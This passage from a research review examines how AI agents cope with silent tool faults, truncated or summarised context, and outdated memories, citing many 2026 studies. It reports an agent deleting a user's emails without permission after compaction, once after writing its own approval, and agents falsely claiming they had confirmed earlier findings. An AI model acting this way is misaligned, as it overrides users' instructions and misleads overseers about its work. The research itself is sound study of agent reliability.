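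When the models had to run the check themselves, they gave few wrong answers, but their average accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they refused to answer most of the time. Warnings from the harness also lowered fault-free accuracy, to 71.8%, while accuracy was 98.1% when the value was withheld. The drop with warnings is hard to explain because the check raised no false alarms on correct results in a separate test. The researchers ran these tests on a company's internal platform and cannot release the logs, so outsiders can't find out what happened.

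### The cost of withholding answers

A guard that blocked every answer would let no wrong ones through, so a low error rate means little by itself. Dip and colleagues therefore report both coverage, the share of tasks that get an answer, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. When 25% of runs have a fault, the open models have 90% coverage and 24.6% risk without a guard, and 67% coverage and 3.3% risk with SilentGuard.

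Per 1,000 tasks, that is about 680 correct and 220 wrong answers without the guard, and about 640 correct and 20 wrong answers with it. The guard removes roughly five wrong answers for each correct one it loses. If faults are rarer, it removes fewer wrong answers, but the ratio stays the same because the guard does not lower accuracy on fault-free tasks.

The guard removes more correct answers for each wrong one when the designers did not anticipate the fault. After fixing the design, they wrote six new fault types and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct ones also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%, so the guard removed fewer than two wrong answers for each correct one. All the remaining wrong answers came from cases where the count check did not fire, for example because the service matched word stems instead of whole words. When the researchers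 built a service that inflated every filtered count and adjusted its other replies to match, the check caught at most 2.8% of the wrong counts.

SilentGuard also does little to recover from faults. A variant called auto-repair, which recalculated failed counts through other queries, got 57.3% of the original faulted tasks right and only 3.0% wrong. This contradicts Dip and colleagues' argument that when a fault repeats on every call, the API cannot supply the correct count, so the only choice is between a wrong number and none. They rejected auto-repair because, on the new faults, it gave 102 wrong answers in 216 tasks and marked 49 of them as verified. That is a good reason not to use it for unknown faults, but an operator who knows how a particular service fails might reasonably prefer it.

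Sending every query twice has no effect on a lasting fault (74.4% wrong), but it works better than SilentGuard when the fault soon disappears. In ToolMaze workflows where only the first call to a tool was faulty, agents completed 60.4% of tasks with automatic retries and 47.6% with SilentGuard. However, the retries also repeated bookings, payments and messages 2.36 times per run.

The extra queries also take time. With SilentGuard, an average faulted run took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used nearly three times as many tokens. Training the model does not remove the need for the queries, since a small model fine-tuned to refuse still had to see the result of the check.

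### How much the count check helps with real services

These experiments used an artificial catalogue. The researchers also tested agents on nine real APIs, giving them documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers by the open models from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The agents did recover in this test, but the count check contributed little. A simpler rule, which rejects any parameter missing from the API's published list, achieved almost the same result alone (21.0% wrong). The rejection includes the list of permitted parameters, so for many of the APIs the agent could find the right name and try again.

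That rule can't help if a filter's name is right but its value is wrong. When the documentation for iNaturalist gave the wrong date format, the service ignored the date, and agents gave wrong counts in 97.1% of runs. SilentGuard reduced this to 20.0% with a different test that changes the filter's value and checks whether the count changes too. With SilentGuard, nearly all the other runs ended without a count, and only 2.9% were correct.

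The researchers also examined 60 of the wrong answers that remained on the real APIs and found that the count check would have caught only 8. In 38 cases, the agent had written a consistent query for a different question, for example by searching for plain words instead of using a field. Li and colleagues found the same problem with a car-sales service whose description listed only "used or new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and received ordinary used cars. No check on the service can catch this error, because the service answered the query it received.

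### Warnings that suggest another tool

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that leaves suspicious results visible and lets the agent decide what to do. The program learns rules from fault-free runs, such as that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program adds a warning and a list of other tools that could help. Across four models, this raised the completion rate on ToolMaze tasks with silent faults from 10.9% to 28.1%.

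The improvement came from the list of tools. When the researchers removed it and kept the warning, agents did no better than without a monitor, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. This fits the catalogue experiments, where 70.1% of answers were wrong after a plain warning, compared with 37.2% after a warning that also named recovery tools. However, wrong answers fell mostly because agents gave no count, and only 9.8% of answers were correct.

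Learned rules detect only implausible results. An inflated count is still an ordinary positive number, so in the tests by Dip and colleagues the rules fired on only 3.5% of faulted runs, compared with 6.2% of fault-free ones. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tried faults based on real incidents, written by somebody who had not seen the rules. The monitor caught about 46% of them, including 25 of 30 errors in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside text.

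Learned rules can be wrong, so there is a good case for giving only a warning when a result breaks one. On fault-free ToolMaze tasks, the monitor's false alarms helped in five cases and did harm in five, and the overall completion rate did not change. SilentGuard leaves a result that breaks a learned rule visible with a warning, and withholds a value only when an exact check, such as the count identity, fails.

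## Text that is cut, summarised or false in the agent's context

SilentGuard deliberately removes a suspicious count from a reply and notifies the agent. Harnesses also remove text to save space, but they don't always notify the agent. The model may therefore read only part of a result, even when the tool returned it complete and correct.

### The marks that a cut leaves

A harness can shorten a long tool result before the model first reads it, drop old turns from the conversation, or replace the history with a summary. How the harness does this determines what the model can see afterwards.

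| What the harness does | What the model can see |
|---|---|
| Slices a structured result after a fixed number of characters | Text that breaks off, with brackets that never close |
| Cuts after a whole line and adds a notice | The notice |
| Cuts after a whole line without a notice | Nothing |
| Replaces an old result with a placeholder | That a call took place and its result is gone |
| Drops the oldest messages | Nothing, unless a remaining message refers to them |
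| Replaces the history with a summary | Usually a heading that mentions the summary, but not what is missing from it |

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how several common agents compact their context. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have a model summarise the history. Claude Code first tries steps that take less compute, such as compressing large tool outputs, and OpenCode can also delete the results of old tool calls. After compacting a conversation, Codex shows the user a warning that the model may become less accurate in long sessions and after repeated compaction.

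Some harnesses notify the model too when they summarise its context. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) quotes the notices from two coding agents. Pi, an open-source agent, puts a sentence above the summary to explain that it replaces the earlier conversation. Claude Code also tells the model that the summary may be out of date and where to read the full transcript, but then asks it to continue "as if the break never happened".

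An agent can notice that text is missing even when nothing marks the cut. In a pilot of ten runs, Woolford and Suzuki used a compaction program that cut the user's request short without marking where. In half of the runs, GPT-6.1 Terra stopped and asked the user to finish the message.

### A third of the results, cut at a fixed length

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured how often a harness cut off its tools' results. The agent tried to diagnose planted faults from records of Linux kernel activity. The harness kept the first 6,000 characters of each result and deleted the rest. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results (34%), and every cut result became broken JSON. The largest prompt in any run filled only 5.75% of the context window, so there was room for more text.

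The tools always wrote their fields in the same order, so cutting the results short kept removing the same fields. Among the shortened results, one list of containers (the separate units in which a server runs its programs) reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls, while the list next to it did in 99.3%. An unclosed bracket suggests that something is missing, but doesn't show which list.

The agent was also much worse at finding faults whose evidence was in the later list. It scored 40 to 55 out of 60 when the faulty process had started during the recording, which put the evidence in the early list, and 0 to 24 when the process had already been running. This doesn't prove that the cut caused the difference, because the second kind of fault may be harder to find. The scores after the repair don't settle this either, because the researchers added two new analysis tools at the same time.

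They therefore ran a controlled experiment that restored only the cut and kept the model, tools and task the same. The table covers faults in newly started processes. All figures except those in the first column are medians per run.

| Harness | Correct culprit | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 |
| Long results cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 |
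| Long results cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 |
| Fields in reverse order, nothing cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 |

The agent still found the answer, but with the cut and the reversed order it made 43% more tool calls and ran twice as many computations without recording more findings.

When the fields were reversed, the agent named the culprit every time, even though the list containing it now came last and was cut from every listing. Before the runs, the researchers had predicted that this loss would lower accuracy. The agent could still find the culprit, a process that caused 14.0% of all recorded events, more than any other, because it appeared in the first rows of every table the agent sorted, and those rows were not cut. The agent would not have this other way to find a culprit that caused few events and appeared in only one field.

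Sehgal and colleagues tried a case like that with a recording from a real system of 21 containers, where the cut deleted all 128 records in the relevant list. The agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the cut. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance, and they leave open whether the cut lowers accuracy. They also did not measure whether the agent recognised that the results were broken. The agent made extra calls, perhaps because it was looking for the missing data, or only because each call gave it less to work with.

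Other harnesses cut text in similar ways. Two of the seven agent frameworks the researchers examined cut tool results by position alone. One keeps only the first 500 characters, and smolagents deletes the middle of any result over 20,000 characters. Only one truncation method in the survey removed whole lines and added a notice. Three frameworks don't cut tool results at all, which fills the context window sooner.

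### Instructions that a summary drops

A summary can also omit something the user said. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task, such as "show me the draft before you send anything", that stay in force for the rest of the session.

Their first experiment was modelled on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b had to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the prompt passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or a similar phrase. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one with five different versions of the user's message.

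The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction. These rates are rough because there were only 20 different summaries.

Repeating the instruction after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The lost instruction may not have been the only problem, because at least one summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

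In a broader test, the researchers inserted one of 15 side constraints into the first user message of a conversation of about 100,000 tokens, then compacted the conversation. GPT-5.4 judged whether the constraint was still there. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. For GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary compactor, the rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the conversations and the prompt. At most 28.6% of constraints that had occurred naturally in coding tasks survived.

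The researchers also checked behaviour by giving a model a new request and two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint. After compaction, the model chose the obedient response about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple repair raised this to 93–96%. A small second model reads each user message and copies lasting instructions into a separate list, which the harness adds to every summary, so the repair does not depend on the agent noticing anything.

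Compaction can lose less than this. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), which describes a compaction product, a large model answered questions about recorded agent sessions with no detectable loss of accuracy after compaction. The questions were about facts planted in the history, and the compacted version could be up to 32,000 tokens long. In the side-constraint tests, the summaries written by language models were typically under 900 tokens.

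Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the agents suspected that an instruction was missing or asked the user about it. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. The omission would be hard to notice, because a summary without the instruction looks like a summary of a conversation in which the user never gave it.

### Different histories, same summary

Compaction poses the same problem as a database that may have ignored a filter. If two histories have the same compacted version, the agent gets the same prompt in both cases and can't tell from it which history occurred. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) write in *Beyond Compaction* that errors in a summary "are not detectable from the compacted context alone". To detect them, the agent needs an outside source, such as the stored transcript, the files it was working on or the user.

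Tirmazi and colleagues model compaction as a game in which one player shortens the history before knowing the question, and another must answer from the shortened text. They prove that the shortest text that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message in a corresponding one-way communication problem. Some questions therefore require a summary of at least a certain length, however good the model that writes it.

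They also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 items, after telling it that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list. The answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, made far fewer errors at the same size. The test is harsh because an arbitrary list has no main points to summarise.

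*Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (Miao, Zhu and Jiang, 2026) reports that ordinary messages containing different information can become identical when a model summarises them in another language. For example, two customers might write in English that they were exhausted, with only one adding the pronouns "she/her". A model then condenses each message into a Spanish note, where the adjective normally has to be masculine (*agotado*) or feminine (*agotada*). Both notes may say *agotada*, and once the harness deletes the originals, nobody can tell which customer stated her gender.

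The researchers wrote 300 pairs of such messages, with similar examples from other Romance languages and from Chinese words for relatives. Five models wrote notes and later answered questions from them. The models recovered 90.0% of the details a customer had stated when they had the original message, but only 34.2% when they had just the note.

The response format affected how the models handled uncertainty. When they could answer "not stated", they often did, and 89.8% of the details they asserted were correct. When they handed the case over to a colleague in a free-text email, only 62.1% were correct, because they stated guesses in the notes as fact, for example by writing "she".

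Miao and colleagues fixed much of this by having the note's writer use a double form, *agotado/a*, for anything the customer had not stated, and telling the note's reader what it meant. All five models improved on a score that combines both kinds of error. However, the smallest model often failed to use the double form, and in the question test it asserted unstated details in 27.0% of cases, up from 2.3%.

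### Agents that know the history is a summary

The study by Woolford and Suzuki comes closest to directly testing whether an agent notices lost context after compaction. It uses a single coding session, in which a user complained that text copied from the agent's window contained unwanted line breaks and spaces. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out how to intercept the copying and clean the text, but its context was compacted before it had written any of the code. Afterwards it built a workaround and told the user the original approach was impossible.

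The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction and changed only how the harness compacted the history.

| Compaction method | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 |
| The researchers' own program | 24 of 35 |
| The same program without its explanations to the agent | 20 of 35 |
| Pi's standard summary | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc, a shortened record with a search tool | 12 of 35 |

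The researchers' program deletes tool results and reasoning, but keeps every user message and everything the agent wrote outside its reasoning, in the original order. The agent also gets an explanation of what is missing and can search the full history.

Most agents knew that they were working from a summary. Of the 35 that received Pi's standard summary, 31 mentioned compaction or described their earlier work as something reported to them. Twelve doubted a particular claim and checked it, but the claim was nearly always about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle. None showed any sign of knowing that it had already chosen a way to intercept the copying.

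Of the 35 summaries, 26 also stated, falsely and without qualification, that an extension could not do what the agent had just worked out how to do. The model that wrote the summary had not seen the agent's reasoning, where the decision was recorded. Several agents then treated the conclusion as their own finding, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed. These statements do not fully explain the lost plans, because agents with strongly negative summaries did not clearly do worse, and some reread the code and overturned the false conclusion.

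Knowing that text is missing is more useful when the agent also knows what kind of text it was. With the explanations from the researchers' program, 8 of 37 searches of the old history were about the design or earlier decisions. Six of those searches returned the plan, and in five of the six cases the run adopted it at once and kept it. Without the explanations, agents also made 37 searches, but none were about the design. The difference in kept plans, 24 against 20, could be chance. Searching could also give an agent false confidence. One agent that used pi-vcc wrote "Now I have the complete context" after retrieving its old file reads but not the conclusions it had drawn from them.

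The researchers selected this session because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the rates don't measure how often agents lose a plan in general. They repeated part of the experiment with a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. It kept the plan in none of 20 runs with the standard summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of their own program.

### Finding what is missing from a text

Models have had trouble finding omissions even when given the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to program code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, had an F1 score of 69.6 out of 100. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models tested this way scored at least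 86.

When Fu and colleagues put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. Their hypothesis is that the mechanism a model uses to relate pieces of text to one another has nothing to act on at an unmarked gap. Even without a confirmed explanation, the result is a good practical reason to include truncation notices.

All the models in that test are long out of date, and a current agent could compare two files with an ordinary program. The test was also easier than an agent's usual situation, in which the original is gone.

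*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes. In one example, a model that judged the whole note passed it despite a missing fact, but a procedure that checked each fact separately found the omission. The paper cites another study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

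The same imbalance appears when the missing text is the model's own reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning traces from four open models and asked the models whether anyone had changed the traces. The models did only slightly better than guessing when warned of possible changes, and no better than guessing without a warning. They often missed even the deletion of the second half of a trace.

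In another experiment, the researchers told the models that a single reasoning step had been added or removed and asked them where. On questions from a broad academic test, the models located an irrelevant added step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but found where a step had been removed in less than 10%. They were no better with their own reasoning than with another model's, so they seem to have been looking for oddities in the text rather than comparing it with any memory of what they had written.

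### Earlier turns that the model did not write

A harness or tester can also insert text and present it as the model's own earlier answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, first identified which of two options each model consistently preferred, such as small independent video games over expensive blockbusters. They then inserted an answer or reasoning that argued for the opposite choice, and later asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted.

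Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the researchers put them, and never raised a false alarm. The rates were considerably higher when the researchers asked in other ways. The model often returned to its usual preference without reporting that the earlier answer had been inserted, so a user reading the conversation would see an unexplained change of mind.

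Results from longer agent records are harder to interpret. Some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, and hidden formatting marks influenced the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 usually denied writing its own successful coding work, so its denials are poor evidence that somebody altered the record.

In the preference test, the model could ask itself the same question again and compare its answer with the insertion. An agent that reads a false statement about its earlier findings may have to repeat the work to discover the error. Those experiments did not test whether an agent doing a task notices, without being asked, that a summary has changed its findings.

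### False reports in a working system

In the experiments above, the researchers usually knew what the agent had lost. *When Errors Become Narratives* records 22 incidents over eight weeks in one working agent system. It shows how false or misleading text got into the context by accident, and how long it went unnoticed. Four of the incidents ended in invented reports to the user, three of them invented by a language model.

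In one case, a model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" based on an error page. A malformed character in some scraped text had caused a request to fail, and the program that collected material for the digest printed the error message into the same stream as its results. The main repair was to send error messages to a separate stream, which did not require any model to get better at recognising them.

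In another incident, the system sent the user an alert and stored it in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software design. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to change a security setting on the computer. The alert was genuine, but nothing in the history marked it as an automatic message that needed no reply.

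A third report arose from true information. The system gave a model a list of recent research papers relevant to the user's project, as background for an evening digest. The model concluded that the project must have been released, and it announced a version number that existed only in an internal file. In both cases, an agent could have checked each statement for accuracy and still gone wrong, because it had misunderstood the text's purpose. The system now removes alerts from chat history and labels background material with its source.

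An agent can also cause a failure that it never sees. After finishing a task, the agent in this system wrote a note in HEARTBEAT.md, using it as an ordinary notes file, but the harness reserved that filename for control messages. For the next 13 hours, the model answered every user message with a short code, which the harness removed before delivery, so the user received nothing.

The failures in the record lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, a backup could not write to an external disk because the operating system had denied it permission. The diagnostic tools also lacked permission and returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal.

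People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the system had sent and noticing something odd. The system had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 other checks. Its operators reviewed 15 of the incidents and concluded that the checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of them. These figures come from one system, whose operators classified the incidents themselves, and they exclude failures that nobody has found.

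## Memories that are out of date

A stored memory can be correct when the agent saves it and become false later because the world has changed. The lookup still works and returns exactly what the agent stored. By contrast, a summary that drops a user's instruction is faulty from the moment a model writes it.

### How an old note becomes the best match

During or after a session, a model saves notes on what it judges worth keeping. When a later task begins, a search step ranks the notes by how well they match the task, and only the top few are added to the prompt. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at IBM. After each task, a model writes one to three short lessons. Another step merges near-duplicates, and the agent later receives either all the lessons or only those relevant to its current task.

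When memory stores receive a new version of an old fact, some keep every version, some overwrite the old one, and some keep the old one but mark it as no longer valid.

Memory systems usually rank notes by their similarity to the question. Many convert the question and each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and choose the notes closest to the question. Others count shared words. Neither method takes the age of a note into account. In an example from *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), a store contains a note that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later note that he rides for TotalEnergies. If a user asks which team he rides for now, both notes match about equally well, because both name Sagan and a team. Murshed tested both methods on 468 real facts that had changed, such as people's clubs, employers and political offices. Embedding search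 ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions, and word matching did so for 59.2%.

An obvious fix is to sort the best matches by date. Murshed measured how often this put the current fact first, and how often two models then answered correctly from the top five notes. All figures are percentages.

| Notes in the prompt | Current fact first | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, dates shown | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
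|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All versions, sorted by similarity | 46.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Same, with the newer of the top two first | 92.5 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Newest version first, older versions kept | 98.9 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| Newest version first, older versions removed | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

The last two setups put the same note first for every question, so the whole difference in their results comes from the older versions further down. Sorting by date even made Qwen2.5-14B do worse. When Murshed reversed the order of the notes, sorting by date helped that model, which suggests that it often treated the last note as the current one. Showing the year next to each note solved most of the problem. The store had recorded the years, but the harness had not copied them into the prompt.

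Memory products can have the same gap. Murshed found that Graphiti, an open-source memory system, correctly marked old facts as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search ignored the marks. In a test with 150 facts, a model answered 59.3% of questions correctly from the default results and 89.3% when valid facts came first. Murshed also found that a later release of Mem0, another memory system, no longer compared new memories with old ones.

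### Changes that nobody announces

A user may explicitly replace a stored home address by saying "I moved to Paris", but often the user never makes such a statement. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "implicit conflict" when a later statement makes an earlier one false without negating it. In the paper's example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the same user mentions having broken a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. If the user then asks for a commute plan, the cycling note matches the request much more closely than the injury does, although the injury matters more.

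The two statements can concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the cycling case, the new statement is about health and affects commuting only indirectly. The user doesn't mention this effect, so an agent has to infer it.

To build the test, a language model invented a user and an initial statement. A model then wrote a later statement that conflicted with the first without saying so, and another model rejected pairs that were implausible or too obvious. The researchers expanded both statements into conversations and hid them among unrelated ones, up to about 150,000 tokens in total. Human experts reviewed and edited every item. The result was 400 scenarios, half of each type, with three questions per scenario:

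- **Recognition:** Does the user still commute by bike?
- **False premise:** Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- **Action:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table shows the percentage of answers that passed. LightMem is a memory system, and CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% without them.

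| System | Overall | Recognition, same attribute | Recognition, knock-on effect | False premise, same attribute | False premise, knock-on effect | Action, same attribute | Action, knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
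| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| CUPMem | 68.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result of any model without a memory system. It usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it directly, but went along with most questions that assumed the belief was still true. GPT-3.5 showed a similar gap in the calculator test between recognising a problem and acting on it.

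Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one example, a user who had settled into life in Portland later mentions relentless dry heat and a bark scorpion in their boot, and the model is expected to conclude that the user has left Portland. The user could just as well be on holiday. A bike maintenance plan could also be reasonable for someone whose leg will heal. The very low false-premise scores may therefore partly reflect a strict standard, since an answer passed only if it showed awareness of the change.

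Researchers have tested newer models on STALE's scenarios, but not under comparable conditions. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) reports 39.5% for Claude Sonnet 5, but the model read only short excerpts selected by a search step. The excerpts included both the old and the new statement in just 58% of scenarios. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the knock-on scenarios into a team task, in which an agent leaves and returns after its teammates have changed things. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% in the best of the ordinary setups. In September 2026, *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) still gave 55.2% as the best model's score on the original test, and nobody seems to have since published a score for the strongest models.

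A related test suggests that models newer than those in the table still have this problem. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, handled an average of only 19.8% of implicit conflicts correctly in their replies.

### Failing to retrieve, to notice and to use

A wrong answer about a changed fact can have several causes. The search may miss the new statement. The model may read the new statement without inferring that it affects the old one. Or the model may infer this and still answer from the old one.

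For questions that required acting on the new state, LightMem's search found the new statement in 67.8% of cases, but 78.6% of those answers were still wrong. Out of every 100 questions, the search missed the new statement in about 32 and found it in about 53 others that were still answered incorrectly, so better search alone would not have fixed most of these failures.

The problem began when the new statement arrived. LightMem found the old statement among the three entries closest to the new one in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

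It is hard to tell whether a model failed to notice a change or noticed it but failed to act on it. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of same-attribute changes when asked about them but acted on only 39%. The model may have noticed the other changes without using them, or it might never have compared the old and new statements without a question prompting it to.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, ruled out retrieval failure as a cause of outdated answers by always giving models the current statement. Each of 74 questions came with four numbered statements, and the models were told that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. When the other three statements were unrelated, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version, accuracy fell to 44.6% and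 87.8%, respectively. All 50 wrong answers across both models gave the obsolete value.

Age was probably only one of the reasons. The obsolete statements often matched real-world knowledge, while the newer ones were invented. For example, the old statement correctly named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the new one named Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training. Both models are also small. On a larger set of questions from the same benchmark, *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90% right when the answer depended on one fact and 60% when it depended on several.

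### When the agent has to act on a memory

These studies scored answers to questions, whereas *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether agents use remembered facts in tool calls. In one task, a customer and a support agent agree on a partial refund and change the amount in a later session, and the customer finally asks for the payment. The agent can learn the amount only from memory, and agents without memory almost never succeeded.

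With embedding search, the latest value reached the prompt in 55 episodes of this kind, but the GPT-4.1-mini agent used it in only 30 (55%). The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automatic check missed some values the agent had reformatted.

The type of memory store made a large difference. Across three models and three kinds of work, agents using embedding search completed 30% to 95% of tasks involving updated facts, compared with 70% to 100% for agents using a store that overwrites old facts and 80% to 100% for agents using a summary that a model rewrote after every session. Summaries lose instructions during compaction, but here the loss helped because each rewrite tended to drop the old value. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 75% of tasks with embedding search and 100% with each of the other two.

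Mishra and Mishra also injected stale records into the customer-support memories. At an injection rate of 30%, success fell by 25 percentage points when embedding search was combined with a store that overwrites old values. Success fell by 20 points with the overwriting store alone, but this drop could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. Adding search brought back old values that the store had removed.

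An agent can fail a task without having overlooked a memory. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the refund tasks even with full transcripts of the earlier sessions. It quoted the correct amount but declined to pay, because the only evidence for the change was its own messages repeating what the customer had told it. It asked for a supervisor's approval instead, as many companies would want it to.

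### A store that stayed empty

Memory can also fail because the system saves nothing new. IBM added the memory system described by Jayaram and colleagues to CUGA, an assistant made up of several agents. One code path never called the function that writes memories. The agents could search the memory store, but it never grew past its initial contents, and nobody saw an error.

The first evaluation, on 50 tasks, ran with the fault, so it tested a store that wasn't learning anything. The team discovered this only after the evaluation had found no significant effect of memory on success or on the number of steps. After the repair, memory raised task completion from 87.8% to 93.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GPT-4.1, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

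The agents could hardly have caught this, because an empty search result can be correct and a new store should be nearly empty. Jayaram and colleagues recommend an ordinary check, outside the model, that the number of stored entries grows.

They also found that the merging step was silently deleting information about where lessons came from, including how many episodes supported each one. Later steps needed that count to choose which lessons to show. But a lesson can be wrong even when its count is accurate. One well-supported lesson was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 items per page by default, so the agent mistook the first page for the last and missed the remaining results.

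### Overwriting, dates and links

When a new fact explicitly replaces an old one, overwriting works well. *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% accuracy for a store that always keeps the latest value and 58.3% for one that keeps everything. But the store has to match notes that describe the same fact. In Murshed's tests, an overwriting store that matched full names ranked the current fact first for 97.2% of questions. When later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", this fell to 16.9%. Perfect matching would have given 82.7%, so most of the loss came from failing to match the notes.

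Overwriting also hides real disagreements. In *MoM* (2026), two reports gave different locations for the same object, and nothing indicated which was newer. A store that keeps the latest value returned one location with full confidence and was right half the time by chance. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a rule-based program that can leave such disputes unresolved. The program made 45% to 68% fewer wrong overwrites on two benchmarks, but settled fewer disputes.

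Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, keep old notes and record how notes depend on one another. Suppose a note about a hotel's availability supports a recommendation, and an itinerary uses that recommendation. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, a model identifies the note that the news replaces. Ordinary code then follows the links and changes the status of each note:

| Note | New status | Use |
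|---|---|---|
| Hotel availability | Superseded | Mainly for questions about the past |
| Recommendation | Needs verification | Still usable, but with a lower rank |
| Itinerary | Historical only | Mainly for questions about the past |
| Unrelated notes | Active | Normal |

Before the agent answers, another model call checks whether the question assumes something that is no longer true.

On 300 test questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. The whole difference came from questions with a false premise (97% against 71%). Removing the premise check lowered overall accuracy to 83%, while removing the step that follows the links lowered it only to 96%, a drop that could be due to chance. The evidence therefore supports the premise check much more than the automatic invalidation that gives PACMI its name. Preserving old notes was also clearly useful.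 PACMI correctly answered all the questions about the past, while a system that rewrote memories in place correctly answered only 42% of them.

The researchers also made the test easier by including only six earlier notes in each case and supplying the links between them. In the cycling example, nobody would have recorded a link between the user's commute and the state of their legs.

### Should a model judge what is current?

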